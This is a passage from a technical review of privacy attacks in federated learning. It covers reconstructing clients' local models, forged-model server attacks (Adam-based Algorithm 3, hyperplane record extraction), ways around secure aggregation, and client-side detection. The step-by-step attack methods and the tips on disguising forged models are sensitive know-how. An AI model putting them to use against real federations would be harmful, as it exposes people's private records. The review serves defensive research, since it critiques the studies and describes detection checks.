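|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Prices (error, %) | 16.4 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 54% |
| Adult (accuracy, %) | 74.4 | 79.6 | 90.5 | 32% |
| Leaf Synthetic (accuracy, %) | 77.0 | 83.8 | 89.9 | 53% |
| AT&T (accuracy, %) | 74.3 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 94% |

On the first three tasks, the copy is still far from the local model, though clearly closer to it than the global model is. With batch normalization, the share on Flight Prices falls to 39 percent.

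The attack works best on Adult by similarity score and best on AT&T by share of the gap closed, and each dataset ranks last on the other measure. Part of the reason may be that Zest ignores how strongly a model reacts, so a copy can weigh the features correctly and still put many people on the wrong side of the income threshold. In images with thousands of pixels, two networks can recognize the same faces from different parts of the picture and so score low on similarity.

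The 94 percent in the AT&T result could also come mostly from extra training, with little in it that is particular to the client. The dataset has 400 photographs, but the clients hold 1,800 records between them, so each photograph appears in four or five clients' data on average. One network could fit all the photographs without trading one client's accuracy for another's. A global model that gets only 74.3 percent of its training photographs right has therefore probably not finished training. If so, a model further along the same training path would fit every client better, including this one.

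The reference model is also doubtful. A network with about 180,000 parameters can easily learn the 150 to 220 photographs that one client holds, so a model at a true minimum of the training loss should classify all of them correctly. The "optimal" local model reaches only 88.5 percent, so it was evidently some distance from the minimum. The client would still have changed it, and a search for a zero update should not end there.

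### Three attacks on the copy

Driouich and colleagues then used the reconstructed models for attribute inference, source inference and sample reconstruction. As before, the first number in each cell is without batch normalization and the second is with it. The first column is for the best earlier method, which works from gradients in the first three rows and the last.

| Attack | Earlier method | Global model | Last-returned model | Reconstruction |
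|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, Flight Prices | 73.1 / 71.9 | 70.7 / 70.3 | 70.2 / 68.6 | 77.8 / 74.2 |
| Attribute, Adult | 67.6 / 64.1 | 61.3 / 60.1 | 62.1 / 59.6 | 73.1 / 70.6 |
| Attribute, Leaf Synthetic | 66.3 / 62.9 | 61.1 / 56.1 | 60.6 / 57.8 | 71.1 / 68.9 |
| Source, Flight Prices | 82.1 / 80.7 | – | 64.4 / 59.7 | 84.3 / 81.3 |
| Source, Adult | 77.6 / 75.1 | – | 61.0 / 60.5 | 79.4 / 78.6 |
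| Source, Leaf Synthetic | 77.4 / 74.6 | – | 61.4 / 59.3 | 79.3 / 77.9 |
| Source, AT&T | 58.9 / 57.1 | – | 52.3 / 50.8 | 63.8 / 61.6 |
| Sample, AT&T | 26.1 / 24.1 | 25.5 / 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.7 | 34.3 / 33.2 |

In attribute inference, the adversary guessed whether a ticket was for a round trip, whether a person in Adult was a man or a woman, and the value of an artificial yes-or-no field in Leaf Synthetic. The earlier method looks for the hidden values whose gradient is most closely aligned with the client's update. Without batch normalization, the reconstruction beats this method by about 5 points on each task. In the preprint's first version, the reported margin was 6 to 10 points.

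The reconstruction has a clearer advantage when a client holds many records. As the clients' datasets grew, the gradient method's accuracy fell from 76 to 62 percent on Flight Prices, from 77 to 61 on Adult and from 73 to 58 on Leaf Synthetic, while the accuracy of the attack on the reconstructed model stayed about the same. That attack tests one record at a time against a finished model, so the other records do not interfere as they do in a gradient.

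The best attack's 73.1 percent accuracy on Adult shows little by itself about what the client leaked, because someone could guess gender about as well without a model. In the standard public file, about 45 percent of people are listed as "husband" or "wife." Reading gender from that entry and tossing a coin for everyone else would be right about 73 percent of the time. The sample of 12,300 records may have different proportions, and the comparison depends on which fields the adversary was given, though Driouich and colleagues list family situation among the data. The gain over the other attacks may still be real.

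For source inference, the earlier method checks which client's returned model fits the record best in each round, then picks the client that wins most often. The reconstruction improves on this by only about 2 points on the three tabular tasks. Using the last-returned models alone does 16 to 18 points worse. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using many rounds, which the simple vote already does. On AT&T, several clients hold the same photograph, so there is no single right answer. If any holder counted as correct, a random guess would be right 45 percent of the time.

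The sample-reconstruction row gives the structural similarity between the recovered and the original face. This measure compares brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 100 percent for identical pictures. The attack on the reconstructed model scored 34, which is low but better than the 26 for gradient inversion. Gradient inversion lost 9.2 points as the batches grew and 5.1 as the number of local epochs rose, while the attack on the reconstructed model held steady or improved. The two did about equally well for very small batches.

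Larger batches made the reconstruction more accurate, as one would expect if batch noise causes the predictor's errors. Raising the number of clients from 10 to 100 on Leaf Synthetic made little difference. A similar test on the faces went up to 40 clients, but Driouich and colleagues reached that number by duplicating existing clients, so the extra clients added no new kinds of data.

A later table in the preprint compares the results without defenses, repeated from earlier, to the results with defenses. Its caption describes networks without batch normalization, but the source-inference figures repeated for Adult, Leaf Synthetic and AT&T are from networks with it.

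### A hundred exchanges and 18 billion unknowns

With nine inputs, the airline network has 134,401 parameters. If the client responded linearly, its rule would contain $134{,}401 \times 134{,}402$ unknown numbers, or about 18 billion. A hundred exchanges supply 13.4 million equations, fewer than one for every thousand unknowns. A nonlinear rule is no easier to determine. Driouich and colleagues remark that 100 exchanges is notably fewer than their theory suggests, but they do not explain why 100 are enough.

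For the airlines, the predictor has two hidden layers of 64 units each. The first hidden layer computes 64 weighted sums of the model's 134,401 parameters, and the predicted update depends only on those sums. The adversary could therefore change the model in at least 134,337 independent directions without changing the predicted update, so the search cannot single out one model.

If the adversary searches by plain gradient descent, he changes the network only in the 64 directions that affect the sums, and the rest stays as it was at the starting point. The preprint's tables of settings list the search's learning rate and length but not its starting point. A random start would leave most of the network random, which is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 84 percent. The search more likely started from one of the models the adversary had already seen.

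The method may then be recovering less than the full local model. Over 1,000 rounds, the global model might stay close to a surface with only a few dimensions. If the surface had 20 dimensions, 21 well-spread exchanges would determine a linear rule, and 100 would be more than enough. But the adversary would learn only how the client responds to models on that surface.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the client's local model is $(3, 2)$, and in each round the client moves the model it receives halfway to the local model. The server sends $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, which all lie on a line, and the client's updates are $(1.5, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. The first component of the update shrinks as the first parameter grows, while the second component is always 1. Along the line, a predictor fitted to these examples therefore gives the smallest update at $(3, 0)$. The adversary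 gets the first parameter right, but all it learns about the second is that the client's updates keep raising it.

A copy of this kind would fit the client's records better than the global model does and worse than the local one does. The results on Flight Prices, Adult and Leaf Synthetic follow this pattern. This match doesn't prove the explanation, but several tests could.

The check that takes the least computation is to look at the size of the predicted update where the search ends. In the example the update is $(0, 1)$, which is large enough for the adversary to conclude that the local model is somewhere else. Researchers, who have the client's data, can also compute the client's actual gradient at the reconstructed model. They can also repeat the search from several starting points, which should lead to networks that behave alike if the messages determine the local model.

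Another test would compare each of the ten reconstructions with all ten local models, which would settle the doubt about AT&T. A reconstruction should resemble its own client's model most if it has captured something about that client, and all ten about equally if it has merely continued the shared training. A further useful test would replace the neural predictor with a crude extrapolation from the last-returned model in the direction of the client's average update. If the extrapolation scores as well, the neural predictor adds nothing.

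The researchers' tuning is another concern because the attack's settings differ from client to client. Among the airlines, the predictor's learning rate ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and the search lasts 6,000 epochs for one airline and 10,000 for several others. An adversary could tune the predictor by checking its forecasts against held-back exchanges, but he could not check the search this way because he does not know the local model. If the researchers chose the search settings by comparing the results with the true local model, the scores are better than a real adversary could expect.

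### The last-returned model as a substitute

Four of the same researchers returned to neural networks in 2024 but did not use the heuristic. In the experiments of Diana and colleagues, a passive adversary treats the last model that the client returned as the local model. The researchers suggest that more sophisticated reconstruction may be possible and leave it to future work. Yet in the earlier experiments, the last-returned model had scored below the reconstruction on every task, and usually below the global model too.

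The clients trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units for 100 rounds, in batches of 32, and the adversary approximated it from a tenth of those rounds. On income records from Louisiana, the adversary guessed gender correctly for 75.3 percent of the records, compared with 60.4 percent for the gradient method. On medical charge records, the adversary guessed correctly whether the person smoked for 95.9 percent, compared with 87.3 percent for the gradient method.

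The smaller batches probably explain much of this. An average Louisiana client took about 45 steps per round, while most clients in the Adult experiment took four, so the Louisiana client's returned model had moved further toward that client's own optimum. Diana and colleagues found that the attack became slightly less accurate as batches grew, and offer the same explanation. The heuristic had become more accurate with larger batches, because it needs accurate examples of the client's response and does not benefit from an overfitted returned model.

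The shortcut did slightly worse than the gradient method when the Louisiana clients held similar data. On income records from all regions, it reached 55.8 percent, compared with 55.0 for the gradient method, while an adversary with the true local model would have reached 78.3. A working reconstruction would help most on these records, and running the 2022 heuristic on those clients would test this directly. No independent group appears to have published a replication on neural networks in 2025 or 2026.

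### The dispute over classification

In *A Novel Model-Based Attribute Inference Attack in Federated Learning*, a workshop version of the work, Driouich, Xu and colleagues claimed that inferring attributes from a model works well for both regression and classification. In experiments by Diana and colleagues, model-based attacks beat gradient-based ones on most regression tasks in the main tests but lost to them in preliminary tests on classification.

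They trace part of the problem to how a classifier uses a yes-or-no field. A linear classifier adds up the contributions of a person's known fields to get a score $z$, adds $\theta_s$ if the hidden field is "yes," and converts the total into a probability of high income. Suppose $\theta_s$ is positive and "yes" means the person is a man. Guessing "man" then always raises the predicted probability, which lowers the loss if the person has a high income and raises it if they have a low income. An adversary who picks the guess with the smaller loss therefore copies the income label, whatever the other fields contain.

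Reconstruction is nearly useless in this situation. A perfect local model and a poor copy produce the same guesses as long as $\theta_s$ has the same sign in both. Regression is different because the target is a number. Suppose the model predicts charges from the known fields of $12,000 for a nonsmoker and $32,000 for a smoker. Actual charges of $30,000 then suggest that the person smokes, and a more accurate model makes that inference more reliable.

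The rule could fail for a neural network if the effect of gender changed direction from one person to another. Diana and colleagues found no such change in their Louisiana data, where being a man consistently raised the predicted chance of a high income. The Adult results in the 2023 revision must have a different explanation. In the standard Adult file, men with high incomes and women with low incomes together make up about half the records, so copying the label would be right only about half the time. The clients with doctorates would shift that average somewhat, but probably not to the 73.1 percent that Driouich and colleagues report. Gender must have affected their network's predictions differently for different people, perhaps because the network had partly memorized the records.

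The two groups' gradient-based results are fairly close. Diana and colleagues measured 71 percent on their classification task, and Driouich and colleagues measured 67.6 percent on Adult. The conflict is therefore mainly about what an adversary can get from the model. Resolving it would require running both kinds of attack on the same clients and comparing the results with guesses made from the label alone and guesses made from the known fields without any model. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* describes a newer gradient-based method that could be used in that comparison. The adversary trains stand-in models on his own data and uses them to learn how gradients differ between records that were in training and records that were not, so he needs none of the client's records.

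## A server that makes a client train alone

An active adversary who controls the server can choose which models to send a client and read its responses, whereas a passive adversary has to guess how the client would respond to models it never received. The active adversary can choose each model to bring the client closer to its own optimum, until the client has in effect trained alone. Diana and colleagues propose this attack for any kind of model, including neural networks, but do not prove that it succeeds.

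### Returning the client's own model

In ordinary training, averaging undoes most of a client's progress toward its local model. For example, the one-parameter client moves halfway to its local model of 3 in each round, and the only other client might move halfway to $-1$. If the global model is 1, the clients return 2 and 0, which average to 1 again. Training has converged, so the first client will never get past 2.

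In the simplest active attack, the server skips the averaging and sends the first client's 2 back to it. The client returns 2.5. The server sends that back and receives 2.75, and after ten rounds the client is within 0.001 of 3. In an earlier gradient-based attack by Lingjuan Lyu and Chen Chen, which serves as a baseline in the experiments below, the server also returned clients' models to them in this way. Lyu and Chen did this to collect more gradients for comparison, whereas Diana and colleagues want the model at the end of the process.

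Progress is slower in directions where the client responds weakly. If the client covers only 1 percent of the remaining distance per round, 50 rounds take it 39 percent of the way.

With a linear model and full-batch training, an adversary who can choose the messages doesn't need to wait for this drift. The client's update is $v - W\theta$, so the client returns $v$ when sent a model of all zeros. Sending a model with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere then reveals one column of $W$. For 11 parameters, 12 forged messages give the exact local model, and the adversary avoids the nearly redundant equations that an eavesdropper can face.

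### Adam on the server

The refined attack, Algorithm 3 in the paper, treats the client as a machine for computing gradients and runs the Adam optimizer on the server. The adversary starts with the last model $\theta^a$ that the client returned. In each attack round he

1. sends $\theta^a$ to the client and receives its trained version $\theta_c$;
2. computes $g = \theta^a - \theta_c$, which plays the part of a gradient;
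3. updates two running averages for every parameter, $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g$ and $s \leftarrow \beta_2 s + (1-\beta_2)g^2$;
4. moves each parameter by $-\alpha\, \hat m/\sqrt{\hat s}$, where $\alpha$ is his learning rate and the hats mark a correction for averages that started at zero.

Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat s}$ makes the step length depend little on how strongly the client responds. Suppose a parameter is 10 away from its optimum and the client covers 1 percent of the gap per round. If the server returns the client's own model each round, the gap is still 8.2 after 20 rounds. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Adam's first step is 0.5. Twenty steps of that length would close the gap, although the steps shorten as the client's response weakens.

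Diana and colleagues add that Adam tends to overfit more than plain gradient descent does, which helps an adversary who wants the model with the lowest training error. They say their experiments confirm Adam's advantage, but their published results do not include the simpler attack for comparison.

They also expect Algorithm 3 to be harder to notice, because the client does not get exactly its own model back and the adversary needs to forge only a few messages. The forged messages need not be consecutive, because a FedAvg client starts each round from whatever model it receives. The adversary can therefore send the true global model for a while and later resume from his stored $\theta^a$.

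### Income and medical records

The experiments use the 128-unit networks from the previous section. In the Louisiana task, ten clients hold 15,982 census records between them and train a model to predict income. In the all-regions task, 51 clients hold 332,900 records in total, each with a fifth of the records from one state or Puerto Rico. In the medical task, two clients hold 1,339 records of insurance charges between them. After 100 ordinary rounds, the server attacks for 10 or 50 more rounds. It then uses the reconstructed model to guess the same hidden fields as before, gender and smoking.

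The table gives the percentage of correct guesses over all clients' records:

| What the adversary used | Louisiana | All regions | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 50 forged rounds | 60.24 | 53.36 | 87.26 |
| Gradients, 50 forged rounds, best rounds revealed to him | 80.69 | 56.12 | 91.06 |
| Last-returned model, no forging | 75.27 | 55.75 | 95.90 |
| Algorithm 3, 10 rounds | 82.02 | 63.53 | 95.93 |
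| Algorithm 3, 50 rounds | 94.31 | 78.09 | 96.79 |
| True local model | 94.31 | 78.31 | 96.79 |

Fifty forged rounds add 19 points on Louisiana and 22 on all regions. On the medical data they add less than one point, because the last-returned model was already close to the best the local model allows. About one person in five smokes in the standard version of the medical file, so answering "nonsmoker" every time would be right for about 80 percent of people.

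The gradient-based attack gains almost nothing from forging unless someone tells the adversary which rounds to use. With that information, the attack nearly matches ten rounds of Algorithm 3 on Louisiana, but a real adversary would not have it.

Algorithm 3 works better on clients with fewer records, because a network can memorize their peculiarities more easily. Larger batches make it slightly less accurate. More local epochs also reduce its accuracy, partly because of how the experiment was designed. Diana and colleagues divide the number of attack rounds by the number of epochs, so a client that makes five epochs per round receives only 10 forged models instead of 50, which gives Adam fewer steps to correct errors. Algorithm 3's lead over the gradient-based attack stays above 10 points. Starting the attack later in training helps a little.

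For linear models, ten rounds of Algorithm 3 gave lower accuracy than eavesdropping with the passive regression. The accuracy was 57.99 percent versus 59.05 percent on Louisiana, and 90.47 percent versus 94.13 percent on the medical data. After 50 rounds the two methods were about equal.

After 50 rounds, Algorithm 3 gives results surprisingly close to the true local model's. On Louisiana, the two accuracies differ by at most a record or two in 16,000, and their spread over three training runs is the same to two decimals. The medical results match in the same way. Diana and colleagues computed the true local model separately, and two networks obtained in different ways usually disagree on a few more records than that. They have published their code, so others could check whether the two models make the same predictions.

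### One bit of information worth 40 points

The 94 percent on Louisiana also depends on how Diana and colleagues divided the records. They put men with above-median incomes and women with below-median incomes in one group, and everyone else in another. After trimming the groups to equal size, they swapped a fraction $0.5 - h$ of each group with the other, then split each group among five clients. Heterogeneity is set by $h$, which ranges from 0 for two similar groups to 0.5 for completely opposed ones.

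The table uses a heterogeneity of 40 percent. If this means $h = 0.4$, they swapped a tenth of each group. At five of the clients, 90 percent of the records then follow the rule "high income means male," and at the other five, 90 percent follow the opposite rule. An adversary already has the incomes, so if he knows which rule applies, he can guess gender from income alone and be right 90 percent of the time.

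To choose the rule for each client, he needs to know only whether being a man raises or lowers the predicted income, which is one bit of information. A rough copy of the local model would show him this. That bit could therefore account for 40 of the 44 points by which the attack beats a coin toss, and only the other 4 require a more detailed model. If "40 percent" instead means 40 percent of the maximum, $h$ is 0.2, the rule is right for 70 percent of the records, and the attack is 24 points more accurate than the rule.

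Diana and colleagues acknowledge that the planted correlation makes every attack easier, but they do not report the accuracy of a guess from income alone. Their results at other levels of heterogeneity show that the correlation only partly explains the attack's success. When $h$ is 0, income does not predict gender in these data, because the two groups are equally large and evenly mixed. Even then, 50 rounds of Algorithm 3 beat the gradient-based attack by at least 30 points, so the network must have learned something about individual records.

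The all-regions task has no artificial split, so its 78 percent is better evidence of what a local model reveals. Men earn more than women on average in the United States, so guessing from income alone would beat chance there too, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 56 to 78 percent in 50 rounds on the same records.

### The cost of tuning the attack

Algorithm 3 requires values for $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Diana and colleagues ran a separate 50-trial search for them in each experiment and kept the values that gave the lowest training loss on each client's data. A server sees that loss only if clients report it. The adversary also needs a client to run the trials on. Running 50 trials of a 50-round attack on the real target would take 2,500 forged rounds, in a federation that normally trains for 100.

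An adversary who wants to fill in one hidden field, such as gender, already has the rest of each record, so he might be able to simulate the client on his own machine with guessed values and tune the settings there instead. Whether settings found this way would work on the real client is untested. An adversary who wants the model itself and knows nothing about the records cannot do this, and the published accuracies are probably better than he could expect.

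### Forged models that extract the records

A server with the same control over messages can recover a client's training data as well as its model. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) shows how to forge a network's first layer so that the client's gradient reveals its records one at a time. An adversary who obtained all the records could train the local model themselves.

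The attack uses ReLU units, which output $\max(0,\, w\cdot x + b)$. A record $x$ affects a unit's gradient only if $w\cdot x + b$ is positive. It then contributes $\delta x$ to the weight gradient and $\delta$ to the bias gradient, where $\delta$ is a number that depends on the model's error on the record. If only one record activates the unit, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives that record exactly. If several do, the result is a mixture of those records.

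The server separates the mixture by giving every unit in the layer the same weights but a different bias. Each unit then responds to records on one side of a boundary, called a hyperplane, and the boundaries are parallel. Subtracting the gradients of neighboring units leaves only the contribution of the records between their boundaries.

For example, suppose a client holds the records $(2,1)$, $(5,3)$ and $(9,4)$. One unit responds when the first feature is above 4, and the next when it is above 7. Let $\delta$ be 2 for the second record and 1 for the third. Without the division by the number of records, the first unit's gradients are $2(5,3) + (9,4) = (19,10)$ for the weights and 3 for the bias. The second unit's are $(9,4)$ and 1. Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's gives $(10,6)$ and 2, and dividing $(10,6)$ by 2 gives $(5,3)$, the record between the two boundaries.

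With a thousand units, the server can test a thousand boundaries per round. It discards the empty slices and cuts the others more finely in the next round. The subtraction works only if a record has the same $\delta$ at both units and, in this version of the attack, from one round to the next. In classification, the server ensures this by setting the output layer's biases to $10^{25}$, which makes the model give every class the same probability whatever the input.

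In the experiments, each client computes one gradient over all its records and sends it to the server. On a dataset of smartphone motion readings with 561 features, *Cutting Through Privacy* recovered 32 percent of 4,096 records after 5 rounds, 71 percent after 10 and nearly all after 50. An earlier attack, which gives the units random weights so that some may respond to a single record, recovered 2 percent in 50 rounds. Using fewer units slows the search, and with 100 instead of 1,000, the new attack recovered 43 percent after 50 rounds.

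The adversary cannot tell which of his results are real, because a slice that holds two records produces a blend of them, which for census data can look like a third person's record. The method therefore keeps cutting slices until they are narrower than a chosen width. That width may be too wide for some records and narrower than necessary for others.

*No More Guessing*, by four researchers who also worked on the earlier paper, adds a test for blends. The server changes the output weights between rounds, which changes each record's $\delta$. If a slice holds only $(5,3)$, its weight gradient might be $(10,6)$ in one round and $(5,3)$ in the next, which are multiples of each other. If the slice also holds $(9,4)$, and the values of $\delta$ change from 2 and 1 to 1 and 3, the gradient goes from $(19,10)$ to $(32,15)$. These are not multiples of each other, so the server cuts the slice again.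 As long as the records in a slice are linearly independent, a blend passes the test with probability zero, apart from rounding.

On 2,048 census records from California, this attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12. The 2025 attack needed 20 rounds, even with the ideal slice width, and after 4 rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones. The newer attack also works for regression and recovers the target value, so the adversary learns each person's income along with the other fields. He only needs to know the range of each feature beforehand.

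Those results again assume one full-batch gradient per round. When a client takes several steps, its own training moves the boundaries before it has finished. *No More Guessing* tested this on a client with 1,024 records for 30 rounds. In the table, the first number in each cell is the correct records and the second is the false ones that passed the test:

| Local epochs | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
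|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 / 18 | 803 / 47 | 804 / 182 |
| 2 | 419 / 20 | 647 / 57 | 863 / 116 |
| 3 | 324 / 29 | 521 / 68 | 761 / 136 |
| 5 | 259 / 27 | 403 / 68 | 547 / 138 |

With multiple steps, the certificate no longer guarantees that a record is real. Up to a fifth of the accepted records are false.

The bottom-left cell is roughly comparable to Algorithm 3, because five epochs in batches of 128 amount to 40 steps per round, about as many as an average Louisiana client takes. The server still recovers a quarter of the records in full, whereas Algorithm 3 uses 50 rounds to guess one field of records that the adversary otherwise knows. However, the client in the newer experiment used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a different network, and a higher rate would move the boundaries further.

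Algorithm 3 has two advantages for an adversary. It doesn't need a fully connected ReLU layer that receives the records directly, or extra tricks to get the records to such a layer intact. The models it sends also look like they came from ordinary training.

### What a client could check

All three attacks rely on a client that trains on whatever it receives. *No More Guessing* states this assumption, but a client that inspected the first layer would find that all its units have the same weights. The server could disguise this by multiplying each unit's weights and bias by a different positive number, which doesn't move the boundary. But the weights would still point in the same direction, which a client could detect by computing their cosine similarity. The output biases of $10^{25}$ in the 2025 attack are even easier to spot. For later layers, *No More Guessing* suggests mixing positive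 and negative weights to look more realistic, although its experiments on census data use only positive values between 0.01 and 0.02.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, developed checks of this kind. They assume that a client knows the architecture, has its own data and keeps the model it trained in its most recent round. The client looks for improbable patterns in the weights and unusual behavior of the loss and gradients. They tested the checks on four attacks that either were presented by their designers as hard to notice or had never been properly examined for visibility. They report that clients can detect all four effectively without any change to the training protocol. One of the four uses the same parallel boundaries and repeated weights as the hyperplane attacks.

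Carletti and colleagues also describe the weaknesses of earlier detectors. One looks for a single record that dominates the gradient, so it misses attacks that don't produce one. It also raises false alarms. Another looks for statistical outliers, but only in a fixed list of layers that its designers considered vulnerable.

Wang and Li (2025) are more optimistic in *Hear No Evil*, where they argue that attacks of this type are inherently limited in practice and that basic monitoring often reveals them. Their detector examines the received model before local training begins, so a client can refuse to train before it leaks anything.

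These studies concern attacks that extract data from gradients. No one appears to have published detection rates for Algorithm 3. Its forged models have no unusual weights, so a client would have to look at how the models change from round to round.

A client could easily detect the published algorithm in its first two rounds. The first forged message is an exact copy of the model the client last returned, so a client that kept its copy, as Carletti and colleagues assume, could compare the two. In Adam's first step, $\hat m$ equals $g$ and $\hat s$ equals $g^2$, so every parameter that the client changed moves by exactly $\alpha$, up or down. The second forged model therefore differs from the first by the same amount in almost every parameter, which no average of several clients' models would do. The adversary could avoid both signs by starting from a slightly altered model and building up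 Adam's running averages from rounds he had only observed.

It is harder for the attacker to hide the attack's effects. In honest training, the global model usually fits a client's records worse than the model the client last returned, because the server has averaged that model with other clients' models. Under attack, the model the client receives fits those records better and better. A client that holds back data for validation, as Diana and colleagues' clients do with 10 percent of theirs, may also see its validation loss stop falling or rise. The client could also measure the distance between each model it receives and earlier global models. Late in honest training, that distance should be small, and the changes should not keep following the client's own updates.

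None of these signs is conclusive. If the clients' data are similar, an honest server's global model also fits each client well. If one client holds most of the records, the average follows its updates closely. Some federations give each client a personalized model. An adversary can also forge fewer messages and accept a less accurate copy. On the all-regions data, that copy would reach 64 percent accuracy after 10 rounds, compared with 78 percent after 50.

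Clients can get a clearer answer by comparing the models they receive. In standard FedAvg, every client selected in a round should receive the same model. Each client could compute a cryptographic hash of its model, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes, and compare it with the others' hashes over a channel the server does not control. Clients could also check their hashes against a public log with one hash per round. A digital signature from the server would reveal whether an outsider had altered the model in transit, but it would not protect clients from the server itself, which can also sign a forged model.

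A server could still pass this check by sending the target's forged model to every client. The other clients would then see their losses rise as the model drifted toward the target's data. The hyperplane attacks avoid this problem because one forged model can extract records from every client that receives it. To detect those attacks, a client has to inspect the model itself.

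## Reading one client's update out of sums and averages

The attacks in the last three sections all need the model that one client sent back. Secure aggregation hides that model from the server. In the best-known protocol, published by Keith Bonawitz and colleagues in 2017, clients add random numbers that cancel in the total.

Suppose three clients have one-parameter updates of 4, −1 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask: 7 for clients 1 and 2, 3 for clients 1 and 3, and 5 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, one client adds the mask and the other subtracts it. The server receives

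- $4 + 7 + 3 = 14$ from client 1,
- $-1 - 7 + 5 = -3$ from client 2,
- $2 - 3 - 5 = -6$ from client 3.

These add up to 5, the sum of the true updates. Real protocols wrap the numbers around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at twelve, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range and reveals nothing by itself about the client's update.

If client 3 disconnects before sending, nothing cancels the masks 3 and 5, and the server gets 11 instead of 3. The remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks, but only if enough of them are still online. This minimum also stops the server from requesting a sum over very few clients.

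In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) describe two benefits people expect from secure aggregation. A large sum should obscure each client's contribution, and if a private detail is still visible, the server should not be able to tell whose it is. The protocol formally guarantees only that the server learns nothing beyond what the sum implies. The server still knows which model it sent out, and it often knows who took part, because it relays the clients' messages.

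The attack on linear models fails if the adversary sees only sums of updates over the same set of clients. Each client's update follows a linear rule, so the sum does too, and solving for the model at which the sum is zero gives only the model the federation converges to anyway. To find one client's local model, the adversary has to separate that client's updates from the others'.

### What a fellow client can subtract

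In a federation of two equally weighted clients, each can do this in one line. Client 1 knows the model $\theta_1^t$ that it returned and receives the average $\theta^{t+1}$ in the next round, so client 2 must have returned

$$\theta_2^t = 2\theta^{t+1} - \theta_1^t.$$

The two clients in the last section have local models of 3 and −1, and in each round they move halfway from the global model to their local model. The server sends 0, client 1 returns 1.5, and the next global model, the average of the two returned models, is 0.5. Client 2 therefore returned $2\times 0.5 - 1.5 = -0.5$. In the following round, client 1 returns 1.75 and then receives 0.75, so client 2 returned −0.25.

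Client 1 now has two complete exchanges. In the first, client 2 turned 0 into −0.5, which gives $v = -0.5$. In the second, it turned 0.5 into −0.25, which gives $W = 0.5$. Client 2's local model is therefore $v/W = -1$, even though secure aggregation worked correctly throughout. The same method works with unequal weights if client 1 knows them.

In Diana and colleagues' two-client medical task, either client could use this method to obtain the models the other returned, and then guess who smokes as accurately as the passive adversary did.

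With more clients, the subtraction leaves the sum of all the others. Wilson (2025), in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*, tries to recover training images directly from such a combined update. The attacking client takes part in two consecutive rounds, subtracts one global model from the next to get the averaged update, and runs gradient inversion on it. Secure aggregation does not hide any of the information this attack uses. With a small image network, 16 images per client and three local steps, the reconstructed images are recognizable when the update averages eight clients, but only some are reconstructed well when it averages 16.

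The attack assumes that all clients use the same learning rate, that each reuses one batch for all its local steps, and that the attacker knows or correctly guesses the total number of images. Wilson also sharpens the results with two techniques that use diffusion models, which are image generators. One technique produces photorealistic pictures that match the raw result only in general shape and content, so a convincing face may not be the face in the data. The attacker decides by eye when to stop that technique.

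The client in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* also manipulates its own updates. The noise that clients add as a defense and the server's filters for suspicious updates sometimes made the recovered images 10 to 15 percent better than with no defense. Neither attack on images isolates another client's update, so neither provides the exchanges needed to reconstruct a model.

### Sums over different sets of clients

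A server that sees sums over several rounds can subtract them from one another, because different clients take part each time. Suppose the three clients' updates stay at 4, −1 and 2:

| Round | Clients | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 6 |

Adding the first and third sums counts client 1 twice and each of the others once. Subtracting the second sum removes the others, so client 1's update is $(3 + 6 - 1)/2 = 4$. The same method gives the other two updates.

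For $n$ clients and $R$ rounds, let $P$ be the attendance matrix, with a 1 wherever a client took part in a round and a 0 elsewhere. If $U$ holds one client's update in each row, the server sees

$$G = PU.$$

The server can solve for every client's update if $P$ has rank $n$, which requires at least $n$ rounds and enough variation in which clients participate. If two clients always participate together, the server can't separate their updates, no matter how many rounds there are.

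The calculation assumes that a client's update is the same in every round, but in normal training it changes because the global model changes. If client 1's update has shrunk from 4 to 3 by the third round, the third sum is 5. The server then computes 3.5, −0.5 and 1.5. All three answers have shifted by half a unit, although the updates from clients 2 and 3 did not change.

### Working out who attended

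Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, consider a server that does not know $P$ but has device statistics that operators routinely collect to avoid draining batteries, such as how many of the last ten rounds each phone took part in.

The sums restrict what $P$ can be. Suppose there are five rounds and three clients. For any one parameter, the five sums form a list that is a combination of the three clients' attendance lists, each made of five zeros and ones. With enough parameters, the server can find the three-dimensional space that the lists of sums span, and every client's attendance list lies in that space.

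Other lists of zeros and ones may lie there too, such as the sum of two clients' attendance lists when those clients never attend the same round. The participation counts rule out most false candidates and link the right one to a particular client. An integer-programming solver searches for each client's list separately, and ordinary least squares then recovers the updates.

Lam and colleagues ran tests on random numbers, with a tenth of the clients in each round and an attendance count every ten rounds. They recovered the complete attendance of 1,024 clients from 2,048 rounds, but none of it from 1,024 rounds. Less frequent counts make the search harder. With a count every 20 rounds, they recovered 23 percent of the attendance lists from 2,048 rounds, partly because the search for each client was limited to ten minutes.

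Most of the tests assume that the server freezes the global model, so that clients compute their updates from the same parameters every round. This makes the server an active adversary, though an inconspicuous one. In most settings with a frozen model and 100 clients training a small image network, the method recovered exactly which clients took part in each round, even though random batches made each client's updates vary.

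When the model was allowed to change normally, success depended on how much each client trained. The paper lists results by dataset size, batch size and number of epochs, but converting these to steps per round shows a simple pattern:

| Local steps per round | Attendance lists recovered |
|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | all |
| 32 | 30 to 52% |
| 64 or more | none |

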